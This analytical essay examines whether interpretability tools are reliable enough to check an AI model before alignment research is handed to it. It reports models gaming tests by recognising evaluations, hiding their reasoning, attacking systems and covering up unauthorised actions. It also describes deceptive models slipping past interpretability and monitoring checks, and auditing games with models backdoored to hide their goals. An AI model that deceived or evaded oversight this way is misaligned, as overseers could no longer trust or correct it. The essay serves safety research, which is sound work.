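An interpretability condition in version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, would bind the company only weakly. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change the contents whenever it likes. He thinks the parts that matter most are the periodic Risk Reports, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals, and the power of senior executives, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit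 Trust to veto big advances in capability. Someone with a veto could refuse to rely on an automated researcher because interpretability was not ready, or could decide that other evidence was enough. thezvi also doubts that the policy reflects the risks of powerful AI, especially where AI automates research.

The Roadmap includes a well-specified goal. Anthropic wanted an automated method for finding ways around its safeguards that would do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. It set a target date of 1 January 2027 and said it would judge success by comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing the new system with bounties it had run between April and September.

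In his essay, Amodei did not say which problems count toward his 2027 goal for interpretability, what share is "most", or how often a tool may be wrong and still be reliable. Anthropic and a critic could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the goal had been met. Even a precise Roadmap goal would not be a condition for proceeding, because Anthropic can revise its goals and does not have to stop anything if it misses one.

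By the autumn of 2026, Amodei was arguing that companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He named interpretability as one of four uses for the extra time, along with alignment, testing and better operations, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*. He also suggested checkpoints, at which a model that reached a certain level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance or go into use. The checkpoints could become a real condition, but NDTV Profit's account doesn't tie them to interpretability, and a developer might try to pass them with behavioural evidence alone.

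In November 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 extra employees to safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident prompted it.

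Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart and China is generally 6 to 12 months behind. He is probably right about the commercial cost. But six weeks is a small fraction of the one or two years that he hoped in 2025 might make the difference for interpretability, and by his own account the American lead over China is now at most about a year.

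According to Mathur, Anthropic now assesses how a significant change to its algorithms would affect safety and monitorability before using the change in training. Monitorability is how easily people can detect what a model is doing, often from its written reasoning. This assessment comes closer to a condition that works in practice. If Anthropic rejects changes that make models harder to monitor, it can rely on easier methods for longer, which would reduce the harm done if interpretability is late.

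Amodei has also promised to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out. This is a serious gap, because the promise depends on checks that can detect the danger, and Anthropic itself argued in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until very late.

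### Anthropic's team changes its priorities

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities over the past year. The team's main long-term aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into parts that people can interpret and working out how those parts interact. It now gives more attention to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has also started research that describes a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction, rather than only in terms of its smallest parts.

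One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If written reasoning becomes less informative, monitors will have to inspect activations directly.

Another reason is that models from Anthropic and other companies have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to explain what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which features of the situation led it to act that way. The team also wants to predict how training will affect alignment in later models.

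These reasons make a persuasive case that interpretability is needed. They also show how much developers have relied on a substitute, models' written reasoning, that may not last. In 2025, Anthropic could have expected that reasoning to serve as a partial check until interpretability matured. If it loses its value before then, developers will be delegating more research while one of their easiest checks gets worse.

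Anthropic does monitor its agents in other ways. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents ran at once on its most-used internal platform, and a monitor examined every action before the agent could carry it out. According to Business Today, the monitor blocked roughly one decision in 47,000, and a second system that reviewed the agents' transcripts sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. This kind of monitoring is well suited to catching forbidden actions, but it would probably be worse at catching an agent that chose a misleading experiment and took only permitted actions.

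The shift also makes Amodei's second rule harder to follow. Finding the cause of unwanted behaviour is most useful if developers then fix it, and anticipating the effects of training is most useful if they change the training in response. Both uses feed interpretability results back into development, so Anthropic, like OpenAI with Goodfire, would need separate tools or results to check the finished model.

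Work that pays off 6 to 18 months after December 2026 will arrive between June 2027 and June 2028, so some of it could count towards the 2027 goal. But building a monitor for known problems or explaining a past incident well is easier than reliably detecting most problems, including ones nobody has seen yet. In 2023, Anthropic said that success at mechanistic interpretability was its best bet in a medium-hard scenario. It is now putting relatively less effort into the most ambitious form of that research.

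### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained that the team was moving away from complete reverse engineering because rapid progress in AI had created new problems and opportunities, and because the field's most useful results so far had come from incomplete understanding. In his introduction to an interview with the team's leader, Neel Nanda, Wiblin says Nanda had come to think that the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead.

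Google DeepMind's team had also learned how easily researchers can fool themselves. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and judged them by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations while using few features at a time. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much a slightly smaller error mattered, even though a perfect reconstruction would be valuable.

They learned more from trying to use the tool in practice. They had predicted that a probe built on sparse autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at removing specific knowledge from a model, though they remained useful for discovering things that researchers hadn't expected.

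The team now tests its work on proxy tasks, which have objective results and stand in for a larger goal. A proxy task is good only if success would convince the researchers that they were closer to that goal. The team also tries simple methods first.

Their leading example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team at Anthropic identified a direction $v$ in the activations that was associated with this recognition, then subtracted some multiple of it while the model was working:

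$$h' = h - \alpha v.$$

The model misbehaved about 8% of the time when a simple subtraction partly suppressed its awareness of being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) stresses that this subtraction worked better than more complex methods.

The example shows that interpretability can make a failed behavioural test useful again without anyone understanding the whole model. The true rate could be higher than 8%, because the method only partly suppressed the awareness. It could also be lower, because changing activations can disturb a model in other ways, and some of the misbehaviour might be a side effect. Still, a developer would have been wrong to trust the 0%.

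Critics of the pragmatic turn worry that researchers will miss the most important discoveries. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments on Google DeepMind's post that this tends to happen to people who ask in advance how their work will have an impact. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. A reply to Ngo defended smaller steps, arguing that they account for the vast majority of progress and that many people think they can reduce the risk substantially.

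Ngo is probably right that proxy tasks favour discoveries whose use people can foresee. But with the kind of basic research he describes, developers can't plan on results by a particular date, which is a problem if AI systems are going to take over alignment research within a few years.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a more specific objection. Researchers compare interpretability methods with methods that take less effort and only look at behaviour, so the work that survives is whatever wins that comparison, even if it produces little understanding. Its example is the tools that translate activations into sentences, which can invent thoughts that a model never had and don't show which part of an activation led to the translation. *An ambitious vision for interpretability* describes a related problem with the field's incentives. Few people want to publish a more rigorous version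 of a result if it looks no more impressive than the last one, so the paper proposes that researchers value rigour more.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, by contrast welcomed the change but thought the disappointment had been entirely foreseeable. He had left interpretability out of an earlier list of unsolved safety problems because he had doubts about it.

The pessimism about reverse engineering may prove premature. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire claimed that most neurons in large language models are much easier to understand than researchers had believed. In a preliminary audit of one model, Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of what he calls neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity) have one main function. This conflicts with the view, held by Leike and many others, that concepts are thoroughly mixed across neurons. In *I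 Can See Everything*, thezvi considers the result important if it holds up, but warns that the 90% is not directly comparable with much lower earlier figures and does not mean that interpretability will soon be solved. Knowing what most neurons respond to is also not enough to predict what a model will do.

The main limitation of the pragmatic approach for the hand-off is that proxy tasks need answers that researchers can check. Researchers can measure whether a probe detects lies in examples they have labelled, but they can't label examples of a strategy that nobody has thought of. Google DeepMind's team doesn't claim otherwise, and says it cannot rule out that more ambitious work will succeed. If developers start relying on AI systems for alignment research in 2027 or 2028, several partial checks will probably be more useful than an unfinished attempt at a complete one, though they may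 not reveal an unfamiliar kind of deception.

### What Google DeepMind's safety plan leaves to other methods

Google DeepMind published a broader technical safety plan in April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The plan has two lines of defence against misaligned models. The first is to train an aligned model, using AI-assisted oversight and methods designed to keep it aligned in unfamiliar situations. The second is to limit the harm if this fails, by monitoring the model and restricting what it can access.

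Interpretability supports both defences. For example, it could help overseers judge a model's work or give a monitor more evidence. But the plan treats it as a way to make the defences more effective, so they can operate before it matures.

A developer can use the second line of defence without first establishing that the model is aligned. It works best against harmful actions, such as stealing data, which access restrictions can prevent. It protects less well against bad research, because an automated researcher with no access to anything sensitive could still recommend a bad training method, and people would have to judge the recommendation on its merits.

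### The three developers compared

Of the three companies, Anthropic expects the most from interpretability and is the only one that has published a date for it. OpenAI's 2023 plan put interpretability before the hand-off of alignment research to AI but allowed for replacing it, and Google DeepMind's plan uses it to strengthen other defences. The table leaves out each company's routine safety testing.

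| Developer | What interpretability is for | Condition of hand-off? | Dates | What stands in if it is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Validating an automated researcher (2023); monitoring and debugging training runs (2026) | A step before hand-off in 2023, though Leike thought it replaceable; no blocking result named in 2026 | None for interpretability; automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Behavioural tests, chain of thought, outside assessors, human direction |
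| Anthropic | Telling aligned from deceptively aligned models; since 2026, more monitoring and investigation of incidents | Amodei expects scans to be a key part of testing top models, but names no result that would block a hand-off | Detect most model problems by 2027; reliable scan between 2030 and 2035 | Monitoring of agents' actions, review of algorithm changes, vetoes by leadership, slower development |
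| Google DeepMind | Solving specific safety problems and strengthening oversight and monitoring | No; the 2025 plan treats it as an aid | None named | AI-assisted oversight, robust training, monitoring, access restrictions |

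## How accurate and how independent a check must be before research is handed to AI

None of the three developers has named an interpretability result that would stop it from relying on an automated researcher. "Once interpretability is mature" wouldn't work as a condition because, like Anthropic's 2027 goal, it is hard to judge. A condition based on the probability that a model is misaligned after passing the check is easier to test.

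Suppose a developer has built a candidate for the job, and the candidate has passed its behavioural tests. Before relying on it, people run an interpretability check that either flags the model or passes it. The risk that remains after a pass depends on three quantities:

- $p$, the chance that a model which passed the behavioural tests is misaligned anyway;
- $s$, the check's sensitivity for those misaligned models;
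- $f$, the check's false alarm rate.

Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-f)}.$$

The risk that a model that passes the check is misaligned equals the share of candidates that are misaligned and pass, divided by the share of all candidates that pass. To turn this into a condition, a developer chooses the highest risk it will accept and doesn't rely on the model until the calculated risk is below that limit.

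### An illustrative example

If $p$ = 10%, $s$ = 80% and $f$ = 10%, then out of 1,000 models that passed their behavioural tests, 100 are misaligned and 900 are aligned. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. The check flags 80 of the misaligned models and 90 of the aligned ones. The other 830 pass, and 20 of them are misaligned, so the risk falls from 10% to 2.4%.

To bring the risk after a pass down to 1%, the check can miss only about 8 of the 100 misaligned models, which means a sensitivity of about 92%. Reducing false alarms hardly helps, since the risk would still be 2.2% if $f$ fell from 10% to 1%.

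False alarms matter much more for how far a flag can be trusted. In the example, the check flags 170 models, of which 80 (47%) are misaligned, so a developer who discards a flagged model is slightly more likely than not to be discarding a good one. If $f$ were 1%, 90% of flagged models would be misaligned.

This makes it hard to act on a flag. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that evidence from a model's internals probably won't persuade people to take strong and expensive action. Redwood still thinks such evidence could win some extra support for safety work or help people understand why an action was so bad. Investigators could also use a flag to decide where to look for bad behaviour, though Redwood warns that if they push hard enough, they might be able to make any model look misaligned.

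A condition agreed in advance makes this problem smaller. If the developer has already said that it will rely only on models that pass the check, a flag is enough to delay the hand-off while people investigate, even if it doesn't prove misalignment. In the example, one aligned candidate in ten would be delayed unnecessarily, which may be acceptable for a system that will do a large share of the company's safety research.

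The least certain number is $p$, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Chance of misalignment before the check ($p$) | Risk after a pass ($s$ = 80%, $f$ = 10%) | Sensitivity needed for a 1% risk ($f$ = 10%) | Share of flagged models that are misaligned ($s$ = 80%, $f$ = 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | No check needed | 7% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 92% | 47% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 98% | 77% |
| 50% | 18% | 99% | 89% |

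People who disagree about how common deceptive models are will therefore disagree about whether a given tool is good enough, but they can still agree on how much a pass should change their minds. A pass divides the odds of misalignment by $(1-f)/(1-s)$, which doesn't depend on $p$. In the example, this factor is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. Lowering the estimated risk from 10% to 1% takes a factor of 11, because the odds must fall from 1/9 to 1/99. A developer could publish the factor, with the evidence for it, and let readers apply it to their own $p$.

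The 1% target is also a choice. In Leike's plan, each automated researcher would help align the next. If five models in a row each carried an independent 1% risk, the chance that at least one was misaligned would be 4.9%, compared with 11.5% if each carried a 2.4% risk.

Developers and evaluators have begun to write standards roughly like this, but without the numbers. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) says that a developer can continue safely only if it can confidently make the four claims that Apollo will examine at OpenAI. The claims about training incentives, evaluations and past behaviour are mainly reasons to think $p$ is low, while the claim that people would detect subversive reasoning is about $s$.

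In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposes that developers write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* by 卜, the guidelines call for monitoring with high recall (sensitivity) on known types of misalignment. A colleague outside the team that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, and each of the senior reviewers can veto the run. These rules are sensible, but reviewers could decide more easily whether to veto a run if they had a minimum sensitivity to compare the evidence against.

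### When both tests miss the same models

The sensitivity in the formula applies only to misaligned models that have already passed the behavioural tests. A developer could easily measure it on the wrong set of models.

Imagine 1,000 misaligned models, of which behavioural tests catch 750. An interpretability check flags 700 of those 750, but only 100 of the 250 that fooled the tests. Its sensitivity over all the models is 800 in 1,000, or 80%. Its sensitivity for the models that matter is 40%. Putting 40% into the formula, with $p$ and $f$ still at 10%, gives

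$$\frac{0.10\times0.60}{0.10\times0.60+0.90\times0.90}=6.9\%.$$

A pass now divides the odds of misalignment by only 1.5, so it adds little to what the developer already knew, even though the check looks good on paper.

The misses could plausibly overlap. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out that a deceptive model could hide from interpretability tools without knowing how its own activations encode its thoughts. He suggested that it could follow a simple rule, such as acting aligned until something very strange happens and only then reconsidering. Such a model would behave well in tests because it wouldn't be thinking about deception at the time, so a probe reading its activations during those tests would have little to find.

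The check might also work better than average on models that cheat by behaving well when they recognise a test, because such a model has to represent that recognition somewhere. Researchers found this representation in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and when they partly suppressed it, misbehaviour reappeared. A developer has to measure whether the check works better or worse than average on models that cheat.

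That requires researchers to build misaligned models that pass the behavioural tests. To be 95% confident that a check's sensitivity is at least 92%, a developer needs to test it on 36 such models with no misses, or 58 with one miss. A check with a true sensitivity of only 92% would flag all 36 about 5% of the time ($0.92^{36}\approx0.05$).

This calculation also assumes that the 36 models are independent examples of the kind of misalignment that might really occur. Thirty-six copies of one planted fault, each with a different trigger, are much weaker evidence. Researchers design the faults with the same understanding of models that went into the detection tools, so the test cases and tools may well have the same gaps.

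A developer could require a model to pass two different checks. Suppose both have the sensitivity and false alarm rate of the original example. If their errors are independent, only 4% of misaligned models pass both, and the remaining risk is about 0.5%. If both miss the same misaligned models, the risk is 2.7%, slightly worse than with one check, because the second check catches no more misaligned models but rejects more aligned ones. A developer would therefore benefit from finding out how much two checks' errors overlap before requiring both.

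OpenAI now combines checks differently to monitor its models during training and use. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that read a model's activations at every token it generates. They pass anything worrying to slower automated investigators, which examine what the model did with its tools and whatever reasoning is available. This reduces false alarms at low cost, but a real problem is reported only if both stages flag it. If the classifiers caught 95% of problems and the investigators recognised 90% of those, the system would catch 85.5%. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

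OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a broader defence in depth, combining alignment training, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Sandboxing helps even if every detector misses the same model, but it offers little protection against misleading research, as do Google DeepMind's access restrictions.

### What it costs to use a check again

So far the developer has used the check once. Amodei's second rule is to avoid scanning and retraining too often, and the formula can quantify the harm of doing so.

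Suppose the developer retrains and rechecks a flagged model, allowing up to five tries in all. Suppose also that retraining never fixes the misalignment, and that each new version has its own independent 20% chance of slipping through. A misaligned model then passes at some point with probability

$$1-0.8^5=67\%,$$

while an aligned model almost always passes. The remaining risk is

$$\frac{0.10\times0.672}{0.10\times0.672+0.90\times(1-0.1^5)}=7.0\%.$$

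Five uses of an 80% check have left the developer roughly where one use of a 40% check would.

Assuming that retraining never works is pessimistic. If each round had a 50% chance of fixing the misalignment, the final risk would be about 3.3%, below 7.0% but still above the 2.4% from using the tool once. Assuming that every try is independent could overstate or understate the risk. If the tool always detects a particular kind of misalignment, repeating the check does no harm. But developers choose changes in response to what the tool flagged, so each version may be harder to flag than the one before.

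Throwing the flagged model away and starting again can avoid the problem. In Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, calls this a mulligan, golfers' slang for a free second shot. If each new model is a fresh draw with the same 10% chance of being misaligned, then 2.4% of those that pass are misaligned, no matter how many the developer tries, because the check's results haven't influenced how the developer made them.

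But the new attempt has to be independent of the failed one. Suppose the 10% is instead the chance that the training method is bad, so that every model it produces is misaligned. If the method is bad, retraining with it only gives another misaligned model a chance to pass the same check, and allowing five tries brings the risk back to 7.0%. New runs of a large model usually share most of their data and methods, and often the same base model, so I don't expect them to be very independent. The mulligan also assumes that the model isn't trying to deceive the tools, as Hubinger notes.

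Statisticians have studied the same problem in depth. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) examines what happens when analysts keep reusing a test set, or holdout set. Once an analyst uses a test result to choose the next model, later scores are no longer guaranteed to reflect performance on new data, because a model can score well by fitting chance patterns in that test set.

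Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, limits what an analyst learns from the holdout data, which the analyst never sees directly. If a result on the training data roughly matches the result on the holdout data, the algorithm only confirms the match. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. The number of questions it can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit too often.

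One of their arguments is simple enough to work through. Suppose a test would mislead us with probability $\beta$ if we had fixed our plan in advance. If we have already seen $k$ bits of results, there are at most $2^k$ different histories that could have shaped the plan, so the chance of being misled is at most $2^k\beta$. With $\beta$ = 0.1%:

- Five earlier pass-or-fail results allow 32 histories, and the bound is 3.2%.
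- Ten such results allow 1,024 histories, so the bound is over 100% and guarantees nothing.
- Twenty results with at most one failure allow only 21 histories, and the bound is 2.1%.

A method called SparseValidate relies on the fact that results reveal very little when nearly all of them are passes. A detailed report on which features were active in a flagged model reveals far more than one bit, so one such report could use up the whole guarantee.

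These bounds don't transfer directly to alignment. With $\beta$ at 20%, the miss rate in the example, the bound becomes useless after three results. Dwork and colleagues were also dealing with sampling error, which a larger holdout set reduces, whereas an interpretability tool can have a systematic blind spot that more data won't remove.

The practical advice still applies. A developer can give the final check to people who don't run the training, have them report only pass or fail, and record how often the check is used. A team that learns only that its model failed doesn't know what to fix, but it can use other tools to diagnose the problem.

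### Training on what interpretability finds

The dispute is sharpest over a more direct use of interpretability, making its results part of the training signal. Amodei, in his "test set" proposal, treats this as something to avoid. Goodfire, whose researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training, thinks avoiding it altogether would be a mistake.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, from February 2026, begins by describing how developers now train a model, evaluate it, adjust the setup and train again, with little idea of what the model is learning. Every example teaches more than its author intended. For instance, a text that solves a maths problem in the voice of a pirate teaches the model to talk like a pirate as well as some maths.

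Goodfire tries to separate these lessons before the model absorbs them. Training works by computing a gradient, which indicates how to change the model so that it fits an example better. With the feature directions $d_i$ from a sparse autoencoder, Goodfire computes a score for each feature:

$$c_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_i(t)\,\big(d_i\cdot g(t)\big),$$

where $a_i(t)$ is how active the feature is at token $t$, $g(t)$ is the gradient with respect to the activations there, and $T$ is the number of tokens. A large score for a pirate feature means that the example is pushing on it. The developer could then keep the maths and discard the accent.

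Simply deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails because the model learns another way to represent the same thing. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this problem, and describes the principle as not fighting the training process.

Its best evidence concerns hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents as fact. Goodfire used a probe to reward a model for avoiding them, but ran the probe on a copy of the model that training didn't change. The model hallucinated less, the method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

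The frozen copy probably helps because the trained model can't improve its score just by rearranging its own activations and has to write something different. The method should therefore be fairly safe for faults that show up in the text, but it is less reassuring about deception. A frozen copy reading a helpful answer may contain no trace of why the trained model gave it, particularly if the trained model acquired its hidden aim after the copy was made.

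Hallucinations are also unusual because people can check whether training worked by looking up the facts. If a deception probe stops giving warnings, the model may have stopped deceiving people, or the probe may have stopped working. Hubinger made this point about developers who find deception by luck and then change the training process, saying they would have no reason to believe the deception was gone rather than hidden.

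Goodfire accepts that using interpretability in training is in tension with keeping it as an independent check, and proposes using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Training tools must take little compute because they run constantly. For a single test before deployment, a developer can use slow and thorough tools, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating the model.

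Whether this works depends on how much the tools' mistakes overlap. Goodfire concedes that it may be hard to make the tools different enough. Its most successful ones so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, and a model that learned to violate it might evade them all. Goodfire has more hope for flexible tools, such as models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It also says all these solutions are hypothetical and need extensive testing before anyone uses them near a frontier training run.

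Researchers could test the idea fairly directly by taking models with known faults, training against one detection tool, and measuring how much the fault shrinks and how much worse the other tools become at finding what remains. If the other tools keep their sensitivity, a developer could train against one and keep the rest out of training. Until someone has shown this for deception in models close to the frontier, the cautious rule seems right for any check that a hand-off depends on, though it doesn't have to apply to every probe for every fault.

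### Hiding the chain of thought from graders

Developers already try to follow a similar rule for a model's written reasoning. In reinforcement learning, language models acting as graders read what a model did and help set its reward. OpenAI tries not to show these graders the chain of thought, so that the model isn't rewarded for reasoning that merely looks good.

A developer has a strong reason to protect the chain of thought as a source of evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, but that changes in training might make this monitoring less effective.

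The rule is hard to follow in practice. OpenAI built a system to detect violations, scanned its earlier training runs, and found that it had accidentally exposed the chain of thought to some graders. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader was used in 1.5% of trajectories (records of a model's attempts at a task). Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing the chain of thought in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

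OpenAI investigated and concluded that the training probably hadn't done much damage. Seeing the chain of thought made no measurable difference to the graders' scores, and by one measure the models stayed about as easy to monitor. Redwood mostly agreed, saying this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

Redwood's remaining worry shows how a check can lose sensitivity without anyone noticing. If a model mentioned a misaligned goal in one in a thousand of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalised it only then, the penalty would apply to 15 trajectories in every million, far too few to change the average scores. Yet frontier training runs are so large that the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal, while remaining just as easy to monitor in every other respect. Redwood put the chance that something like this had happened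 at perhaps 3%. It also thought the model's reasoning would probably still reveal any attempt to do something harmful, so the main loss would be early evidence of misalignment.

Hiding the reasoning isn't a complete solution either. Redwood notes that training on outputs alone can still affect the chain of thought, and that later models can inherit problems by training on text from earlier ones. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), an OpenAI study, found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase models' control over what they write in their reasoning. Better base models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. These are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but OpenAI's researchers conclude from them that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought.

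A check may be less sensitive on a new model than on the one where it was tested, even if nobody has trained on the check or reused it. A developer that relies on the check therefore has to measure its sensitivity again for each new model. For a successor built largely by AI, the developer will have to do this when people know least about how the model was made.

### Hubinger's levels as another standard

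In a 2022 essay, Hubinger proposed judging progress by what kind of question a tool can answer and what it can withstand, rather than by how often it is right.

He distinguishes best-case from worst-case transparency. Best-case transparency means picking a part of a model and understanding it. Worst-case transparency means being able to tell whether something exists anywhere in the model, which is much harder and is what the absence of deception requires. He also separates tools that work on ordinary models from tools that work on models trying to evade them, and asks whether a tool still gives correct answers after developers have trained on its results. This produces eight levels:

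| Level | What people can do | Works on models that try to evade the tools? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Understand most of the important parts of a trained model | No |
| 2 | Understand how those parts developed during training | No |
| 3 | Train on findings about individual parts without making them misleading | No |
| 4 | Tell whether a property exists anywhere in the model | No |
| 5 | Tell how and why such a property developed | No |
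| 6 | Train on findings about the whole model without making them misleading | No |
| 7 | Detect any such property and its development, including deception | Yes |
| 8 | Train deception away and know that it has gone | Yes |

Hubinger expected researchers to solve parts of different levels at different times, so that progress would be less tidy than the table. In 2022 he thought there had been essentially no progress on level 3. He thought the best way to reach it was to understand each change that training makes to a model, which is close to what Goodfire is now attempting.

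His most important point for a hand-off is that tools at levels 4 and 5 work only if the model isn't deceptive. Without level 7, people can't tell whether it is, so they can't know whether to trust the results. This is the most extreme form of the problem of overlapping misses, because the tools catch honest mistakes very well but almost no deception.

Level 6 offers a possible way around this. Developers could check for a property that deception requires, such as long-term planning, and train the model not to have it. This is probably easier than catching a model that is actively hiding its deception. It works only if deception does require that property, and Hubinger acknowledges that a model with a short planning horizon might still cooperate with later versions of itself.

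Hubinger's levels are stricter than the formula. Level 7 calls for tools that always work, whereas a developer with $p$ at 10% could accept a check that misses 8% of misaligned models and still reach a 1% risk. For a limited hand-off with other safeguards in place, the formula seems more useful because it accounts for the benefit of partial tools and shows how much a better one would reduce the risk. But it is only as accurate as the estimate of $s$, and the levels are a good guide to when that estimate will mislead. A sensitivity of 92% on models that don't try to hide their misalignment belongs at level 4 at best, and a developer shouldn't assume it applies to models that do.

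The levels also make it harder to insist that interpretability be finished first. Hubinger thought that more researchers using existing methods might be enough to reach level 1 for a few very important models. Reaching it quickly for any model would probably require automating a substantial part of the work. If so, a developer that demanded level 7 before using any AI labour would be asking people to get through most of the levels without AI help.

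## What interpretability can detect today

Auditing games give some idea of how far today's tools are from Hubinger's level 7. In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden fault, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. Access to the model's internals has helped in some games, but when researchers compared interpretability directly with behavioural methods, the behavioural methods mostly did as well or better. In the largest comparison, interpretability helped least on the models that hid their faults best.

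### Four teams and a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game built around reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, that reward models have these biases, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

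The model also began to exploit biases that this training had not covered. Nothing connects the 52 behaviours except the belief that reward models score them highly, so the researchers could be fairly sure that the model was pursuing high scores. They also trained it never to reveal this goal.

Four teams investigated the model. The three that had a sample of the training data identified the objective and produced the list of biases. Their breakthrough was finding a few texts about the biases in that sample. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed.

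The quickest success took one researcher 90 minutes and used a sparse autoencoder, the tool that splits activations into features. The researcher gave the model a sentence describing an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the features that became active, and found one linked to the texts about reward models. The researchers later found the texts just as well by typing the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning and doesn't use the model's internals. Finding them therefore didn't require extracting hidden information from the model, though it had first looked that way.

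The sparse autoencoder did better at explaining a specific odd behavior, such as the model putting chocolate in an omelette. Searching the training data for similar text only turns up more recipes. The features active while the model writes the recipe include some for reward model biases, and by switching these on and off, the researchers showed that the features caused the model to add chocolate.

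The game's results are good evidence that interpretability can diagnose a fault, but weaker evidence that it can detect one, because after an initial period of open-ended investigation the organisers gave every team an example of the bad behaviour and asked for its cause. The game also included no fault-free models, so it couldn't measure false alarms. Anthropic concluded that the work didn't yet show whether interpretability adds value to audits in practice.

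### What happens when AI agents do the auditing

Unlike people, AI agents can play the same auditing game as often as researchers like without remembering the answer. In these games, the player looks for behaviours planted in a model. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that one such agent had found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on a much larger scale. They made 56 faulty versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. One version flatters users, for example, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations that showed it, and half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess. Some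 only imitated evasive answers, while the others also received a penalty for confessing, which made them harder to audit.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the model under investigation and had at most one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on each model with each tool.

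Some of the tools used internals:

- **Steering** adds a chosen direction to the model's activations, such as one meant to make it more honest, and shows the answer with and without the change.
- **Sparse autoencoders** listed the features active on 50 general questions.
- **The logit lens** takes activations from a middle layer and converts them into tokens using the step that the model normally applies only to its last layer. The result is roughly what the model would write if it stopped computing there.
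- **Activation oracles** are language models trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary language.

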